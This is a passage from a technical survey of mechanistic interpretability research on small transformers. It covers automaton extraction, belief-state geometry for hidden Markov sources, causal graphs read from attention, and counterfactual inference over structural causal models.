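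A network can easily answer the first kind of question but not the second. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, therefore divided the space of final activations into regions and treated each region as a possible state. When the regions disagreed with the proposed automaton, the researchers had either found a counterexample or needed to divide a region further. They extracted Moore machines, which are automata with a label on every state.

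They trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 tokens from seven small languages and tested them on strings of 100. For six of the languages, the method extracted exactly the planted automaton in 17 of 18 runs, usually in less than half a second. In one case, the transformer and the extracted automaton agreed on only 95 percent of the last ten positions in the test strings. The automaton was correct, so the disagreements were the transformer's mistakes. Extraction can therefore recover a rule that the model follows imperfectly.

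Parity failed again. Over the last ten positions, the transformer was right 45.8 percent of the time, and the extracted automaton matched the transformer's output 49.6 percent of the time. When a transformer doesn't generalise, there may be no small automaton to find, and the method keeps adding states until it reaches its time limit.

L* has no access to the planted automaton, so its successes count as rule recovery. But the transformers had an easier task than a language model, because their training labels gave the automaton's state after each token. In further experiments, transformers trained only on valid strings did not represent the state that an automaton enters after an irreparable error. Extraction also showed that some models had learned the wrong language despite a perfect score on a common accuracy measure.

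Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, first approximated a BERT-style transformer with a machine that has continuous states, then applied L* to that machine. They judged the result by the share of strings on which the automaton and the transformer agree. Adriaensen and Maene object that the extracted states then belong to the intermediate machine rather than the transformer. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) looks for states in the transformer's own neurons, in models that write out intermediate steps. It scores two prompts that lead to the same state by the overlap between their active neurons. If each prompt activates ten neurons and they share eight, twelve are active in total and the score is 8/12, or 0.67.

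L*'s running time grows polynomially with the number of states, which is manageable for Adriaensen and Maene's languages. The automaton behind the taxi rides has about 21 million states, one for each combination of current intersection and destination.

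## Hidden Markov sources: how a model represents uncertainty about the hidden state

Anyone who knows a finite automaton's starting state can follow it exactly from its tokens. A hidden Markov model (HMM) gives an observer less to go on. It moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move, and the same token can come from several different moves. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a small example that we can write as a grammar:

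- A → 0 B
- B → 1 C
- C → 0 A, or C → 1 A, each with probability ½

This source repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. A reader who starts at an arbitrary point can only assign a probability to each state.

Suppose an observer initially gives each state a probability of ⅓ and then sees a 1. B always emits a 1, C does so half the time, and A never does, so the 1 is twice as likely to have come from B as from C. A leads to B, B to C, and C to A, so the observer now gives C a probability of ⅔ and A ⅓. If the next token is another 1, only C can have emitted it, so the source must now be in A. If it is a 0, the source is equally likely to be in A or B.

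In general, let η be the row of probabilities, and let $T^{(z)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits token z and moves to state j. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities as

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the denominator is the probability of seeing z.

### A triangle of beliefs

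Shai and colleagues call η a belief state. An optimal predictor must distinguish two histories whenever they imply different probabilities for any future string, and the belief state contains the information needed to do so. They therefore predicted that a transformer trained on an HMM's output would represent the belief states and preserve their geometry. With three hidden states, η consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state.

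For the main experiment, Shai and colleagues chose a source called Mess3, which has infinitely many reachable beliefs, compared with seven for the source above. Mess3 has three states and three tokens, a, b and c, one matching each state. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. After "a", the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). After "ab", it is about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The observer never becomes certain of the state, because any state can emit any token.

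Each token applies a fixed function that squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner. The set of reachable beliefs is therefore a fractal, made up of three smaller copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller copies, and so on.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers on Mess3 strings of ten tokens. For every possible input, they computed the exact belief b and recorded the final residual-stream vector a. They used linear regression to find the matrix W and offset c that made $Wa + c$ as close to b as possible. The mean squared error was 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability, and the plotted values of $Wa + c$ reproduced the fractal.

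The fit was poor early in training and improved gradually, so the architecture alone did not produce the final fit. It also held up when Shai and colleagues fitted the map on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle. This last control is easy to pass, because a linear map from 64 numbers has far too few parameters to fit random labels for 59,049 ten-token strings.

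### How surprising is the result?

One reader of the LessWrong post that announced the result thought the fractal was largely an artefact of how the post displayed the data, but withdrew the objection after being told that a single linear projection of the residual stream produces the picture with no further processing. The fractal comes from Bayesian updating, though, so finding it in the network is no more remarkable than finding the three probabilities.

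Another reader argued that even this was to be expected from the good regulator theorem (roughly, anything that controls a system well must model it). A sequence model that predicts well has to track the probabilities of the hidden states somehow. Other commenters answered that the theorem doesn't determine how a network stores these probabilities, so the finding that a linear map could recover them was still new. The reader agreed that this was new but did not find it surprising.

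A third, more damaging objection is that for Mess3, the belief contains the same information as the next-token probabilities. The probability that token a comes next, for example, is about 0.11 plus 0.66 times the belief in the matching state. The network has to compute next-token probabilities anyway, so the Mess3 experiment can't show that the network tracks anything more. The linear fit is still not quite guaranteed, because a transformer's output layer works with the logarithms of those probabilities.

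### Beliefs that predict the same next token

In the source that emits 0, 1 and a random bit, different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token:

| Tokens seen | Belief in A, B, C | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance of a 0 after one more 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ | ⅔ |
| 10 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 1 |

A recurrent network that merged these three beliefs would predict the next token perfectly but do worse on the one after it. A transformer might be able to merge them without this loss, since later positions can attend to the original tokens and recompute the belief. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's implications are much less obvious for transformers than for recurrent networks.

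They tested this with a five-state source that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 exactly when the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. No single layer of the trained transformer represented the belief states well, but the layers' concatenated vectors did. Distances between beliefs in this combined representation matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network therefore held information useful only for predicting tokens after the next one. Concatenating the layers also gave the regression at least four times as many inputs, which probably explains some of the improvement over single layers.

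The final layer can drop these distinctions, since no later computation uses them. Good prediction does not require a linear representation. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves this task perfectly without one, so the linear form comes from ordinary training.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary language model that saw the HMM's output only in its prompt. For every source except Mess3, linear maps from the model's activations recovered the beliefs better than maps from the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms.

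### What the linear map recovers

The linear map recovers an ideal observer's belief about the current state, not the state itself, which the tokens may never reveal. It can recover that belief only in as much detail as predicting future tokens requires. Suppose an experimenter replaces state A with two identical copies and has the source choose between them at random. The probability of every string stays the same, so no amount of training could reveal which copy the source is in.

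Infinitely many HMMs can generate the same process. A reply in the LessWrong discussion described one canonical choice, the epsilon machine, which groups all histories that imply the same probabilities for every future and makes each group a state. For Mess3, this machine has infinitely many states, although three are enough to generate the data. A transformer can still represent these states in two dimensions because they all lie in one triangle.

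Like any probe, the regression needs true labels, which here are the beliefs. Another reader asked whether someone could infer an HMM and the arrangement of the activations from data without knowing the beliefs. The answer was that this should be possible but might be difficult in practice.

### Does the network use the belief?

One commenter asked whether setting the transformer's residual stream to a chosen belief would change its predictions to match. Shai's team had not tried this. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (*Pretty Linear Liars*, 2026) later tried it on the same trained network and found that editing the residual stream along the directions from ordinary regression barely affected the output.

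The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction v of the activations, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}(v, f)}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where f is the target, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the activations along v, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. Take one direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and another for which both are one in a million. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 1, so the nearly silent direction dominates. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights become about 0.495 and 0.0001.

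Emneby and colleagues compared both kinds of regression with distributed alignment search, which looks directly for the plane that gives the best intervention results:

| Method | Error in decoding beliefs | Error after intervening | Variance along the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

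The most accurate probe was by far the worst guide to what the network uses. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the lowest intervention error, so the second row shows what a well-chosen penalty can achieve. They also intervened on the vector just before the output layer, where some direction has to control the next-token probabilities, which for Mess3 are equivalent to the beliefs. The experiment identifies the right directions, but it can't show that the network uses an earlier belief to compute a later one.

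### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule processes tokens one at a time, while an attention layer combines them all at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how one-layer transformers deal with this on Mess3 sources. The best that attention can do is to add up a separate correction for each token:

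$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big].$$

Here π is the belief before observing any tokens, and each bracket is the change in the belief about the state at position d from observing token $z_s$ alone.

Suppose the source moves to each of the other two states with probability p = 0.15 and emits the token matching its state with probability 0.6. A single "a" raises the belief in its matching state from ⅓ to 0.6, and this correction is multiplied by 1 − 3p = 0.55 at every later step. For "ab", adding the corrections gives beliefs of about 35, 53 and 13 percent in the a state, the b state and the third state, compared with exact values of 32, 51 and 17 percent.

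The factor 1 − 3p is an eigenvalue of the source's transition matrix. The formula predicts that attention to a token n steps back falls as $(1-3p)^n$, whatever the token is, and attention in the trained networks did fall this way. After attention, the activations formed a fractal different from that of the exact beliefs. This fractal closely matched the formula's prediction when the matching token had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The MLP then transformed it into the fractal of the exact beliefs.

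If p is greater than ⅓, the factor is negative, so each correction changes sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head should not be enough. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head predicted worse, while two heads that pushed in opposite directions solved the problem. This is strong evidence for their account, because they predicted a specific failure from the source's rules and then observed it.

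### Reading off the transition rules

The attention pattern reveals part of the planted rule. A researcher who saw attention multiplied by 0.55 at each step, and who knew that the data came from a Mess3 source, could infer that p = 0.15. A researcher who didn't know the type of source could not, because many transition matrices share the same eigenvalues. Piotrowski and colleagues worked in the other direction, from a known matrix to the attention pattern.

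The belief triangle suggests a more general method, in which a second regression could estimate $T^{(z)}$. If $\eta$ is the belief before token z, multiplying the belief after z by the model's probability for z gives $\eta\,T^{(z)}$, which is linear in $\eta$. But Shai and colleagues fitted the triangle to beliefs computed from the true matrices, so the estimate would partly reproduce those matrices.

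*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested a simpler approach on two-layer transformers, using sources with four hidden states and six tokens. It sorted the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states using the true labels, and counted how often one cluster followed another. The table gives the KL divergence between the true transition probabilities and those estimated from these counts, so lower is better.

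| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the tokens revealed the state clearly, an untrained network did about as well as a trained one, so learning contributed little to the success. Training helped noticeably only in the middle case. Probes for beliefs were no more accurate on the trained networks than on the untrained ones, and a probe given only the last four tokens matched or beat both. Shai and colleagues' checkpoint control is therefore important for Mess3, and a baseline using recent tokens would also have been useful.

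The failure in the last row may come from the method. When tokens say little about the state, an ideal observer's beliefs stay close together and don't form four clusters. Alternatively, the networks may not have tracked the hidden state at all. X stopped training once the loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the optimum, and when tokens are this uninformative, a model might get that close while ignoring the hidden state.

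### Sources made of several parts

A reader of the LessWrong post wondered what a network would learn from two or three independent HMMs whose outputs were combined. Tracking them jointly means assigning a probability to every combination of states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of HMMs. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran an experiment of this kind with five independent sources. They encoded each combination of outputs as one of 432 arbitrary tokens, so nothing in the tokens themselves showed that there were five sources. Each source has a three-dimensional hidden state, so representing beliefs about all five jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while representing them separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10.

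After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the activations, whereas joint beliefs would have needed 135 dimensions. The main model had only 120 dimensions, but models with 480 gave similar results, so lack of space does not explain the difference. Each part had its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. The token embeddings already varied in only about 12 dimensions, and their principal components grouped the tokens by their hidden parts. A researcher without any labels might therefore discover how the tokens were put together, though not the rules by which each part changes.

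The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so the beliefs about the five parts become correlated and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still began with about ten dimensions, and at high noise levels they added more only later in training. This suggests a bias towards representing the parts separately even when a joint representation would fit the data better. As with Mess3, however, the belief about each part was equivalent to a prediction of that part's next output, so the networks may have separated their predictions without tracking anything further ahead.

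*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to sources that respond to each other's outputs. An observer who sees all the outputs can still hold a separate belief about each source, and linear probes recovered these beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one source with the corresponding belief from another sequence moved the prediction about 98 percent of the way to the correct new one, although some other sources could not be steered this way.

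In another pair of sources, hiding one source's outputs raised the number of dimensions an ideal observer needs from 8 to about 22. In the trained networks, the number of dimensions that held 95 percent of the variance rose from 16 to 27 on average. Whether a network represents the planted parts separately therefore depends on both how the experimenter built the source and what the training text reveals.

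Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process can be written as two sources in feedback. The same text may allow several such divisions, and it is unknown which one a transformer would use. The researchers consider finding beliefs without labels the key next step towards testing pretrained language models.

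## One causal graph behind every sequence: reading it from attention

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) uses a task in which every variable is a visible token, unlike a hidden Markov source, whose state never appears in the text. Only the causal graph's edges are hidden, and the model has to learn which earlier token each token depends on.

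The causal graph is the same for every training sequence. Each position either has one earlier position as its parent or is a root with no parent. A transition table gives the probability of each token given its parent token. Nichani and colleagues draw a new table for every sequence, so a model can learn the graph once but has to estimate the table from each new sequence. They choose the last token at random, and the model must use the table to predict the next token, with the last token as its parent.

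Suppose positions 2 and 3 depend on position 1, position 4 depends on 2, position 5 depends on 3, and the sequence is "baabca". The tokens whose parent is an a are the b at position 4 and the c at position 5, so a sensible prediction for the next token whose parent is an a is ½ for b and ½ for c. If the graph were a chain, with each position depending on the one before it, the two earlier a's would have produced an a and a b, and the prediction would be ½ for a and ½ for b.

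### A solution in two layers

Two attention layers are enough for this task. In the first, every position attends to its parent and copies the parent's token into its own residual stream. In the second, the last position attends equally to all positions whose copied parent token matches its own token, and averages the tokens it finds there. The output is the frequency

$$\hat\pi(s' \mid s)=\frac{\text{number of arrows from a token } s \text{ to a token } s'}{\text{number of arrows from a token } s}.$$

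On "baabca", the last position attends to positions 4 and 5. If the graph is a chain, the first layer attends to the previous token, and the second attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, where it continues "A B … A" with B.

### Why training finds the parents

Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent can find this solution when no position has more than one parent. At the start of training, attention is uniform and the second layer is almost inactive, so the model predicts each token in proportion to its frequency in the sequence. Training then raises the attention from position i to an earlier position j according to the score

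$$g_{i,j}=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu_\pi(s')}\,\Pr(s_j=s,\;s_i=s')\Big]-1,$$

apart from a common factor and a small error. Here $\pi(s'\mid s)$ is the table's probability of s′ after a parent s, and $\mu_\pi(s')$ is the long-run frequency of s′. The score is high if the tokens at j and i tend to form pairs that the table favours.

When j is the parent of i, the score equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens,

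$$I_{\chi^2}(Y;Z)=\sum_{y,z}p(y)\,p(z)\left(\frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}-1\right)^2,$$

which is zero if they are independent. Any other earlier position is connected to i only through i's parent. According to the data processing inequality, information cannot increase as it passes along a chain, so no earlier position shares more information with i than the parent does. Nichani and colleagues show that the score of a non-parent is at most the average of its own information and the parent's. The parent therefore has the highest score.

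If each bit in a chain differs from its parent with probability 0.1, the correlation between parent and child is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, and their chi-squared information is the square of that, 0.64. A bit differs from its grandparent with probability 0.18, so their correlation is 0.64 and their chi-squared information is about 0.41. For bits like these, the score is the correlation between the two tokens multiplied by 0.8, the correlation built into the table.

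| Earlier position | Correlation with the token | Chi-squared information | Score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Grandparent | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parent's lead in the score is smaller than its lead in information, but attention to the parent still grows fastest.

Changing the table between sequences can widen this lead. Suppose bits flip with probability 0.1 in half of the sequences and 0.9 in the other half. Over the whole training set, a child matches its parent exactly half the time, so pooling the sequences would show no link between them. The parent's score is still 0.64, because the squared correlation is the same under both tables. The grandparent's score is 0.51 under one table and −0.51 under the other, so it averages to zero.

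By the end of this stage, each position that has a parent gives it nearly all of its attention, with a shortfall of order 1/T in a sequence of T tokens. A root has a score of zero for every earlier position, so its attention stays roughly uniform. The proof covers a simplified network in which only two blocks of weights can change and the first layer is trained before the second. It also requires long sequences and tables that give every token some minimum probability and, on average, favor no token. Under these conditions, the trained network also works on tables unlike those in training, because it has learned the arrows separately from the tables.

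### What the trained networks contained

For their experiments, Nichani and colleagues used a transformer variant whose weights are easy to read. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, and every token and position has its own coordinate. They prove that this variant can compute the same functions as an ordinary transformer without MLPs. They trained all of its weights on sequences of 20 tokens, using a chain, a graph of separate pairs and a random graph.

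In all three cases, the block of first-layer weights that links positions to positions came to match the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every arrow and a 0 elsewhere. Nearly all the other weights stayed small, except those in the blocks that match tokens and produce the output. Across 20 random graphs, attention from a position to its parent averaged 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054. Uniform attention would have given about 0.14.

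This is rule recovery, at least for the arrows. A researcher who had never seen the graph could find them by taking the largest weight in each row, without a probe or labels. The attention pattern is also stronger evidence than usual, because these networks have no MLPs and information can move between positions only through attention.

Roots make the graph harder to read from attention. Nichani and colleagues also trained a more standard network with MLPs and random embeddings. Its average attention again resembled the adjacency matrix, but in the random graph the roots attended to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly. A reader could easily mistake this for an arrow from position 1. If half of the positions are roots, as in the 20 random graphs on average, taking every position's strongest link would produce about twice as many arrows as the graph contains.

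### Several parents and the exclusive-or

If every non-root position has k parents, the first layer can use k heads, each copying one parent. The second layer then attends to positions whose parents all match those of the next token. Nichani and colleagues trained such networks on three graphs, two with two parents per position and one with three, and each head learned one set of parents. The heads had to start from small random weights, since identical heads would receive identical updates. The researchers left a proof for this case to later work.

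The mutual-information argument can fail completely when there are several parents. Suppose two parents are independent fair coin flips, and the child equals their exclusive-or with probability 0.9. Whatever value one parent takes, the child is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each parent alone provides zero information about the child. Together, the parents have a chi-squared information of 0.64 about the child. A rule that ranks positions one at a time would treat both parents as unrelated to the child. Nichani and colleagues did not test this case in their experiments, because they drew their tables at random, and a random table almost always makes each parent informative on its own.

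*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) proves a result for tokens with several parents, using a network that scores whole sets of positions. Every token in the data depends on tokens at the same fixed distances back, such as one and three steps, and the transition table again changes between sequences. The network has two attention layers with a feed-forward layer between them, and it trains on an ordinary next-token loss. The feed-forward layer first learns the parent set, using a modified chi-squared information. Each head in the first attention layer then learns to attend to one parent, and finally the second attention layer strengthens. Scoring sets can in principle detect an exclusive-or of two parents, because the pair is informative even though neither parent is informative alone.

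The first attention layer may copy other tokens along with the true parents, and the feed-forward layer then selects the relevant ones. Someone who read only the attention weights could therefore mistake the extra tokens for parents.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, allow any graph in which parents come before children. They show that if every head is trained to maximize ordinary mutual information, all the heads end up attending to the same parent. They instead give each head its own objective, based on the marginal effect of one particular parent on the child, and prove that the attention then converges to the adjacency matrix. On a graph with ten positions, their method recovered every arrow, as did two classical search methods that were also given the order of the positions.

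This result is weak evidence of what a language model would learn, because the network never predicts a token. The objective multiplies each attention weight by an information score computed beforehand, so training amounts to picking the highest score for each head. The proof also assumes that each parent has a different marginal effect, which rules out exclusive-or, where neither parent has a marginal effect.

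### When the graph changes between sequences

D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, reversed the task by fixing the transition table and varying the graph between sequences. In each sequence, every token depends on the token k steps back, where the lag k comes from a small set such as 1, 2 and 3. The model has to work out the lag from the sequence and use the token that many steps back to predict the next one.

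D'Angelo and colleagues construct a three-layer solution by hand:

1. The first layer compares each token with its candidate parents. It divides its attention among them in proportion to how probable the table makes the token given each candidate.
2. The second layer collects these weights from the whole sequence.
3. The third layer attends to the candidate parent of the next token whose lag has the highest average weight, and copies its token.

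They call the whole mechanism a selective induction head. For example, suppose bits flip with probability 0.1 and the lag is 1 or 2. When a token matches the one two steps back but not the one just before it, lag 2 gets a weight of 0.9 and lag 1 gets 0.1. When the two earlier tokens are equal, each lag gets 0.5. If the true lag is 2, the average weights over a long sequence are 0.66 for lag 2 and 0.34 for lag 1, so the third layer selects lag 2.

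Trained three-layer networks matched the accuracy of this construction. Their attention was almost identical to the construction's in the first and third layers and differed somewhat in the second. D'Angelo and colleagues tried various combinations of heads, but no two-layer network could solve the task with three lags, and using more than three layers gave no improvement. With only one head per layer, the trained networks did better than the hand-built version, by a method the researchers could not interpret. They have proved only for special cases, including two lags, that the correct lag gets the highest expected weight, though simulations support the general claim.

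The first layer attends to every lag that occurred in training, so it reveals the set of possible graphs. Only the third layer shows which graph produced a given sequence. Links in the third layer are shifted by one position, because each position attends to the parent of the next token rather than to its own token's parent.

### Attention as a covariance matrix

Nichani and colleagues and D'Angelo and colleagues used small networks and knew what to look for. *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) makes the much broader claim that the last attention layer of an already trained transformer contains a causal graph for each input, which a standard causal discovery algorithm can extract.

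Their argument starts from a linear structural causal model. Let X be the list of variables, G the matrix of direct effects and U independent noise. Then

$$X = GX + U, \qquad X=(I-G)^{-1}U, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(X)=(I-G)^{-1}\big((I-G)^{-1}\big)^\top,$$

if every noise term has variance 1. An attention layer computes its output as Z = AV, where A contains the attention weights and V the vectors that the layer mixes. If the entries of V are also independent across positions with variance 1, the covariance of the output is $AA^\top$. Rohekar and colleagues equate the two covariances, so that A plays the part of $(I-G)^{-1}$. An algorithm can then calculate partial correlations from $AA^\top$, remove the links between tokens that are conditionally independent, and orient some of the remaining links. The result is an equivalence class of graphs, with allowance for hidden common causes.

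In Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, the method is adapted to GPT models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. They divide each row of A by the token's attention to itself, which undoes the normalisation that makes the row add up to 1. For a chain 1 → 2 → 3 in which each direct effect is 0.5, the rescaled matrix should be

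$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.25&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 0.25 is the indirect effect of variable 1 on variable 3. The covariance between them is also 0.25, but it falls to zero once we condition on variable 2, so the algorithm correctly removes the direct link.

The method therefore requires attention to contain total effects along every path, whereas the first layer in the experiments of Nichani and colleagues contains only direct links. Applied to direct links, the method would recover the wrong graph. For example, in a chain where every position attends only to the one before and the first attends to itself, $AA^\top$ links only the first two positions. The GPT version would fail on this chain, because most tokens give themselves no attention and the rescaling would divide by zero. Rohekar and colleagues use the last layer, so this does not refute their method. But in the last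 layer of the two-layer solution, the final position of "baabca" attends to positions 4 and 5, and neither is a parent of the final token or the next one. These links do reflect a shared dependence, since all the tokens depend on the same hidden table, but they are not the planted arrows.

### The assumptions and the board games

Rohekar and colleagues prove that the true graph belongs to the recovered class if several assumptions hold. A separate causal model must generate each sequence, the independences among the tokens must match the graph exactly, and the output vector at each position must uniquely represent that position's token. They also assume that V is independent across positions and justify this by the central limit theorem, but that theorem concerns the shape of a sum's distribution and does not make the values at different positions independent.

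This assumption is harder to defend in deeper networks. Earlier attention layers mix the tokens, so by the last layer the vector at position 5 may contain information about positions 1 to 4. Rohekar and colleagues treat the earlier layers as computing a context, which they assign to the noise terms. But their derivation needs those terms to be independent, and mixing makes them dependent. In the network of Nichani and colleagues, a single layer can create this dependence, because two positions with the same parent both hold a copy of its token. Any causal influence that passes between tokens in an earlier layer can also be missing from the last layer's weights.

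The derivation leaves out another restriction. Attention weights are never negative, so the matrix cannot represent a negative effect, in which increasing one variable lowers another. In a chain where each bit is usually the opposite of the one before it, every direct effect is negative.

The 2023 work applied the method to sentiment classification and recommendations, where nobody knows the true graph. Board games allow a more controlled test. Rohekar and colleagues gave sequences of random legal moves to two GPTs, one trained on about 132,000 real Othello games and the other on about 2.9 million chess games. They used the results of the independence tests to calculate a confidence score for the graph recovered from each sequence. The score is high when the p-values for independent pairs are spread out and those for dependent pairs are concentrated near zero.

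The models were more likely to make a legal move when this score was high. In Othello, the difference in score between legal and illegal moves was statistically significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves when the researchers used all the tests the algorithm needs. With raw pairwise attention alone, it was significant only at 20 moves. Removing attention heads with low scores did less damage than removing those with high scores.

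These results suggest that partial correlations extract something from attention that the raw weights do not show, but they don't establish that it is the causal graph. Attention might just be more sharply structured when the input resembles the model's training data, which would raise both the score and the share of legal moves. In one four-move Othello opening, the recovered arrows match the way earlier moves made later ones possible. The rules of Othello determine which moves enable which, so a researcher could draw that graph for thousands of games and count how many of the recovered arrows are correct. The main tests instead compare the score with the legality of moves.

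Researchers can also test for independences in a model's predictions, which avoids assumptions about attention. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) applies such tests to 45 two-layer models trained on a graph in which one parent has two children. Once the parent's value was in the sequence, the models' predictions for one child no longer depended on the other child's value. The models also treated the two children as interchangeable. Any sufficiently accurate model would pass these tests, whatever its mechanism.

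### When attention matches the graph

Attention shows the planted arrows only if the task makes the model use them. Nichani and colleagues used a new table for each sequence, and the arrows appear in the first layer because the model needs parent–child pairs to estimate that table. If the table had stayed the same, the model could have memorised it and predicted perfectly from the last token alone, with no trace of the graph in its attention.

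The sequence must also list causes before their effects. If an experimenter wrote the chain of bits backwards, the network would learn the same attention pattern and every arrow in the recovered graph would point the wrong way.

Each parent must also carry some information about the child on its own, unless the training process can score parents jointly, and the model needs enough heads to keep the parents separate. The researcher has to read a layer that still receives unmixed tokens, or know what the earlier layers have moved. Roots need separate treatment, such as masking the suspected link to see whether the model's predictions change.

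Finally, attention has to be the only way the model can use the parent. Later layers can pick out the relevant tokens from a broad average, as they did in the bracket models with uniform attention. The simplified network of Nichani and colleagues rules this out by design. In an ordinary transformer, a researcher would need an interchange intervention on the copied parent token to confirm the link.

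## Many causal models in one network: decoding a different graph for each case

Nichani and colleagues' networks could store the causal graph in their attention weights because every training sequence had the same graph. A network that handles thousands of graphs has to retrieve or compute the right one for each input, so researchers have to look for that graph in the activations.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained one transformer on 59,049 structural causal models (SCMs). Each SCM has four variables, which follow

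$$V_j = w_{jj} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}V_i + U_j,$$

where $U_j$ is Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. The six weights $w_{ij}$ with $i<j$ are the possible arrows. A weight of 1 means that $V_i$ raises $V_j$, −1 means that it lowers it, and 0 means that there is no arrow. The four weights $w_{jj}$ are constants. Each of the ten weights can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and Butkus and Kriegeskorte used all of them.

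### An invented language of experiments

Every SCM has an arbitrary four-letter name, such as ARTQ, and the training text contains two kinds of string about it. A data string gives the name, up to two interventions, and one noisy sample of the four variables. An inference string gives the name, one or two observed values, and up to two interventions, followed by the mean and standard deviation of each variable's counterfactual value.

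That last part is a counterfactual. Suppose $V_2 = V_1 + U_2$, and someone observes $V_1 = 1.0$ and $V_2 = 1.4$. The noise $U_2$ must have been 0.4. If $V_1$ had been −2.0 instead, $V_2$ would have been −2.0 + 0.4 = −1.6, with no uncertainty. A fresh sample with $V_1$ set to −2.0 would have new noise, so $V_2$ would average −2.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.3.

For 1,000 of the SCMs, the training text contained only data strings, with no counterfactual answers. The network's mean error on counterfactual questions about these SCMs was 0.016, compared with 0.017 for the other SCMs and 2.24 for a baseline that always gives the average answer. Numbers in the text have one decimal place, so an error of 0.016 would result if about one answer in six were off by 0.1.

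The network can't have memorised these answers. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it must have combined a causal structure learned from the data strings with a general method for counterfactual inference. They are probably right, but the test requires only modest generalisation. Every SCM has 20 neighbours that differ in a single weight, and the training text had counterfactual answers for almost all of them. The network had to identify which SCM a new name referred to, but it didn't have to reason about an unfamiliar kind of SCM.

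### Learning about interventions by reading

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal models, distinguishes three levels of causal question: which things occur together, what happens if we intervene, and what would have happened if something had been different. Data from a lower level generally don't determine the answers at a higher one. Pearl argued in 2018 that neural networks trained to predict passively observed data can therefore answer only questions at the first level.

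Butkus and Kriegeskorte accept the hierarchy but reject this conclusion, because the text a language model passively observes can describe other people's interventions. They quote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where Alice works out what she will do if the cake makes her larger or if it makes her smaller. The data strings are a simplified version of such text. In a thread about the work, Butkus (2025) notes that Pearl and other critics have since acknowledged that text contains causal information, but hold that language models merely reproduce it. The 1,000 SCMs without counterfactual answers are a reasonable reply to that version of the criticism.

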